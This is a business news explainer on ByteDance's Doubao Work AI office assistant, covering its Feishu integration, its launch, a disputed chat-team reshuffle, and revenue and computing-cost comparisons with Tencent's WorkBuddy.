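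ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August with 30 days of free access, TechNode reported. The day before, news had come out that the teams behind TRAE, a programming tool, and Coze, a platform for building AI agents, would also join Doubao. Doubao Work can divide a job into steps and use the software needed for each. With the user's permission, it can operate a browser and other programs on their computer, or continue a long job on a remote machine after they switch their computer off, according to Beijing Business Today's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026).

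The connection to Feishu gives Doubao Work an advantage over an ordinary chatbot. It can draft an agenda for a client meeting from the Feishu messages, documents, calendar entries and meeting notes that the employee is allowed to see, whereas someone using the Doubao app has to explain who the client is and what happened last time. A company that keeps its records in Feishu would find it harder to move to a competitor's assistant.

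Selling it may be difficult. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business AI company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies are less used to paying for software subscriptions than American companies are. He said Chinese companies buy tools to cut costs and work more efficiently, so an assistant has to fit closely with how a particular business operates.

ByteDance also moved people away from ordinary chat, though how many is disputed. LatePost, which reported that ByteDance was halving its general chat team, wrote on 23 September that some people might lose their jobs. Liu Xing, Doubao's head of public relations, denied the report the next day. Liu said the team had fewer than 50 people, of whom 11 were affected and three were leaving, according to TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026).

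Eleven people would be about a quarter of the team. LatePost may have reported an earlier plan or counted more kinds of transfer, and Liu had an obvious reason to make the change sound small. But Liu also said that some of the work had moved to the shopping and office teams, so by both accounts ByteDance was shifting effort from conversation to products that earn money.

Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026) reports that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users by November, and that ByteDance said it had reached over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses within three months. That is about 5.5 million yuan a day, more than five times what the Doubao app was earning in the first half of the year from a far larger audience. However, Feishu already had paying customers, and it is unclear how much of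 the 2 billion yuan is new income rather than income from contracts that ByteDance moved to the new product.

Tencent's WorkBuddy is ahead, with more than 10 million daily users and annualised revenue of over $500 million. It processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, about 10 million per daily user. Tencent therefore earns roughly 0.1 yuan per million tokens, while Huxiu's estimate of ByteDance's computing cost works out at 0.7 to 1.3 yuan for the same number. Tencent's costs may be lower, and much of the text may be repeated input that is cheap to process. But an assistant that works for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers a few questions, so Doubao Work could have many paying customers and still lose money.

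ByteDance is now trying to sell to companies as well as individual employees. In early December, it opened a feature that lets businesses create AI "coworkers" for their staff to share, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work's AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026).
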